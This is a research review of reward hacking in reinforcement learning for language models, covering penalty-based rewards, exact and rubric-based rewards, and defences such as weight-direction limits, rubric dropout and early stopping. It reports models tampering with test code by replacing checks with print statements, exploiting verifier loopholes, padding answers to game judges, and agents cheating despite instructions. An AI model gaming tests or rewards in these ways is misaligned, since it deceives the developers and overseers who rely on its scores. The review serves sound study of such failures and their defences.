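Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent rollouts with their reward-model scores. It also sees which ones got a positive advantage, since those are the habits that training is about to strengthen. It looks for questionable behaviour that recurs across prompts and writes at most one new penalty, such as a penalty for stacking several questions into one reply. A smaller model then checks every rollout against the current list, and the reward becomes

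reward-model score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

A reply that scores 1.4 and triggers two penalties gets 0.4. The program removes a penalty once the sampled rollouts no longer trigger it.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to counselling patients and writing short stories. The table gives scores on a separate benchmark for each task.

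| Task | Reward model alone: best | Reward model alone: final | With penalties: best | With penalties: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories | 58.9 | 54.8 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The reward model gave higher scores to the policies trained without penalties, although their benchmark scores were lower. The higher peak scores with penalties matter more than the higher final scores, because a developer could have avoided most of the late decline by stopping training earlier. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the main counselling results, which might have favoured the method. But with Kimi-K3 as the grader, the final scores were still higher with penalties (4.06) than without (3.54).

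Most of the policies' habits were harmless in a single answer but became absurd when repeated across many. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. The habits also spread to the reasoning, which the reward model never scored. In story writing, the share of rollouts whose reasoning named the web forum the prompts came from rose from 1 to 59 per cent. Scoring the reasoning carries a different risk, since it can make the reasoning a less reliable record of what the model is doing.

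Baldo and colleagues also tried retraining the reward model. They added about 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000. In each new pair, the better answer avoided all the discovered habits and the worse one showed at least one. Accuracy on the reward model's test set barely changed, from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent. A policy trained on the new reward model still hacked it, mostly with different tricks. Correcting known errors once was evidently not enough to prevent hacking, and testing on fixed pairs did not reveal this.

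Dynalize can penalise a habit only after the habit appears in the rollouts, and checking every rollout takes extra computation.

### When the check is exact

A test suite doesn't reward style, but it can be incomplete, and sometimes the policy has access to it. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, permission to edit the function that tested their programs, though the prompt didn't suggest doing so. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing every test.

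Both models began by trying to rewrite the tests, but failed because their own programs couldn't pass the new checks. After about ten steps, they mostly went back to trying to solve the problems. Honest solutions remained rare, and after about 25 steps both models returned to tampering, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could never fail. The same sequence occurred with all five random seeds.

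The models seem to have relapsed because they rarely succeeded. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them legitimately, although Llama still relapsed. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct rollouts could count in each update, both models began tampering earlier under a lower limit. This is one way a sparse reward can encourage hacking. If legitimate solutions are almost never rewarded, a shortcut that works even occasionally provides most of what the policy learns from. Easier problems or a better starting model would then make training safer as well as faster. Wu and Tang acknowledge that removing write access would be simpler.

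The problem itself can also contain a loophole. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics prompts that contained one. The verifier's rule accepted answers that used the loophole, and the training reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps. The true reward, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.51, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two.

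In June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported reward hacking by companies' most capable recent models. In later METR tests described in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, an Anthropic agent exploited a loophole after the programmer had told it not to cheat or use workarounds. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* compared five models on tasks adapted from METR and another research group, Palisade. OpenAI's o3 gamed the tasks most, often despite instructions not to. These tests measure finished models, so they can't show which training reward, if any, caused the behaviour.

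A model that learns to cheat at one task may also misbehave at others. Wu and Tang cite several studies, including a 2025 one by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, as evidence that gaming a score can develop into deception that persists after training. Wang, Tian and colleagues propose in their survey that the policy learns to treat the evaluator as something separate from the task, which would carry over to any other task with an evaluator. If they are right, an exact reward with a loophole may be dangerous beyond the narrow task it scores.

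### Judges and rubrics

A language model that judges answers is a learned reward even when it follows a written rubric, and surface features of an answer can sway it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add known biases to a judge to see when a policy starts to exploit them. Other researchers have measured how often judges err in ordinary training.

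*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tracked the criteria that the training judge newly credited a policy with satisfying. It counted a credit as wrong if three stronger judges all rejected it. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and showed no upward trend.

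Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the better one made about a seventh as many. They accepted answers that met only half of a two-part requirement, counted points that an answer only implied, or gave credit for mentioning the right topic without making the required point.

Even a perfect judge would not correct errors in the rubric. Even with the stronger training judge, judges given the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges shown only the answers preferred the untrained one. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

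*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of this to adding up the criteria. After a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on summed medical criteria, its score for covering the rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria, which physicians wrote to check whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the trained model was told only "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

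The incentive to hack the reward existed before training. In 300 answers from the untrained model, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Length was more a symptom of the problem than a cause, since cutting the trained model's answers by 42 per cent did not change the physicians' score. The harm did not extend to writing and dialogue, where two judges working without a rubric both preferred the trained policy.

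### Which defences suit which reward?

Exact rewards are the easiest to repair, because a developer who knows about a loophole can close it. For unknown loopholes, Deng and colleagues limit how training can change the weights. They first train briefly on clean examples, find the main directions in which the weights moved, and allow later updates only in those directions. With five directions per weight matrix, the true reward was 0.53 after two passes, compared with zero for ordinary training. That version avoided reward hacking for about 200 steps, while a version with one direction had still not begun hacking after 400. The method needs clean examples, and tighter limits restrict how much the model can learn.

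Wu and Tang use pairs of everyday sentences to find a direction in the model's internal activity associated with taking shortcuts. This direction separated rollouts with tampering from the rest with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lowering the advantage of rollouts that scored high on this direction suppressed tampering more reliably than removing the direction while the model was writing.

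With learned step scores, PURE limited both padding and empty answers by bounding the total score and using a verifier. This combination is hard to use for counselling or fiction, where there is no known answer to check a response against.

Grouping a rubric's criteria can limit reward hacking without a verifier. The method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding what to do next. A group earns its points only if the answer meets all its criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. The physicians' score was 36.8 with this method, compared with 26.0 for summing the criteria's points, and coverage was also higher. The score was still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

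In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignore a random 30 to 50 per cent of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so no single trick raises the reward every time. The ignored criteria are the same for every rollout in a group. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions with a weaker judge and used a stronger one to score its answers to other questions during training. Late in training, the stronger judge's score averaged 57.4 per cent with half the criteria dropped and 50.4 per cent without dropout. In medicine the scores were 30.1 and 28.2 per cent. Dropout mostly slowed the decline, since the science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 without dropout. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins, and a developer could combine this with dropout.

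An ensemble of reward models is harder to fool than a single model if its members make different mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite experiments in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation. One of the cited papers, by Eisenstein and colleagues, states in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Models trained on the same preferences are likely to share some errors, and averaging their scores can't remove those.

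Updating the reward helps against reward hacking when the updates keep up with the policy and add new information. PRIME gets that information from a verifier, and Dynalize gets it from a language model that reads the rollouts. Baldo and colleagues found that retraining the reward once on earlier exploits helped very little.

Stopping training early is the simplest defence against reward hacking and a useful baseline for judging the others. Rubric dropout looks less impressive against this baseline, because the best score reached at any point in training was 69.8 with dropout and 67.5 without it in science, and 31.5 with dropout and 31.2 without it in medicine. It is hard to know when to stop, though, because the training reward keeps rising.

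*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a signal that doesn't require a second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the program compares the probability of those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities converge as the policy learns the rubric's requirements. In all four training runs, the gap between them was smallest within 100 steps of when the stronger judges' scores peaked.
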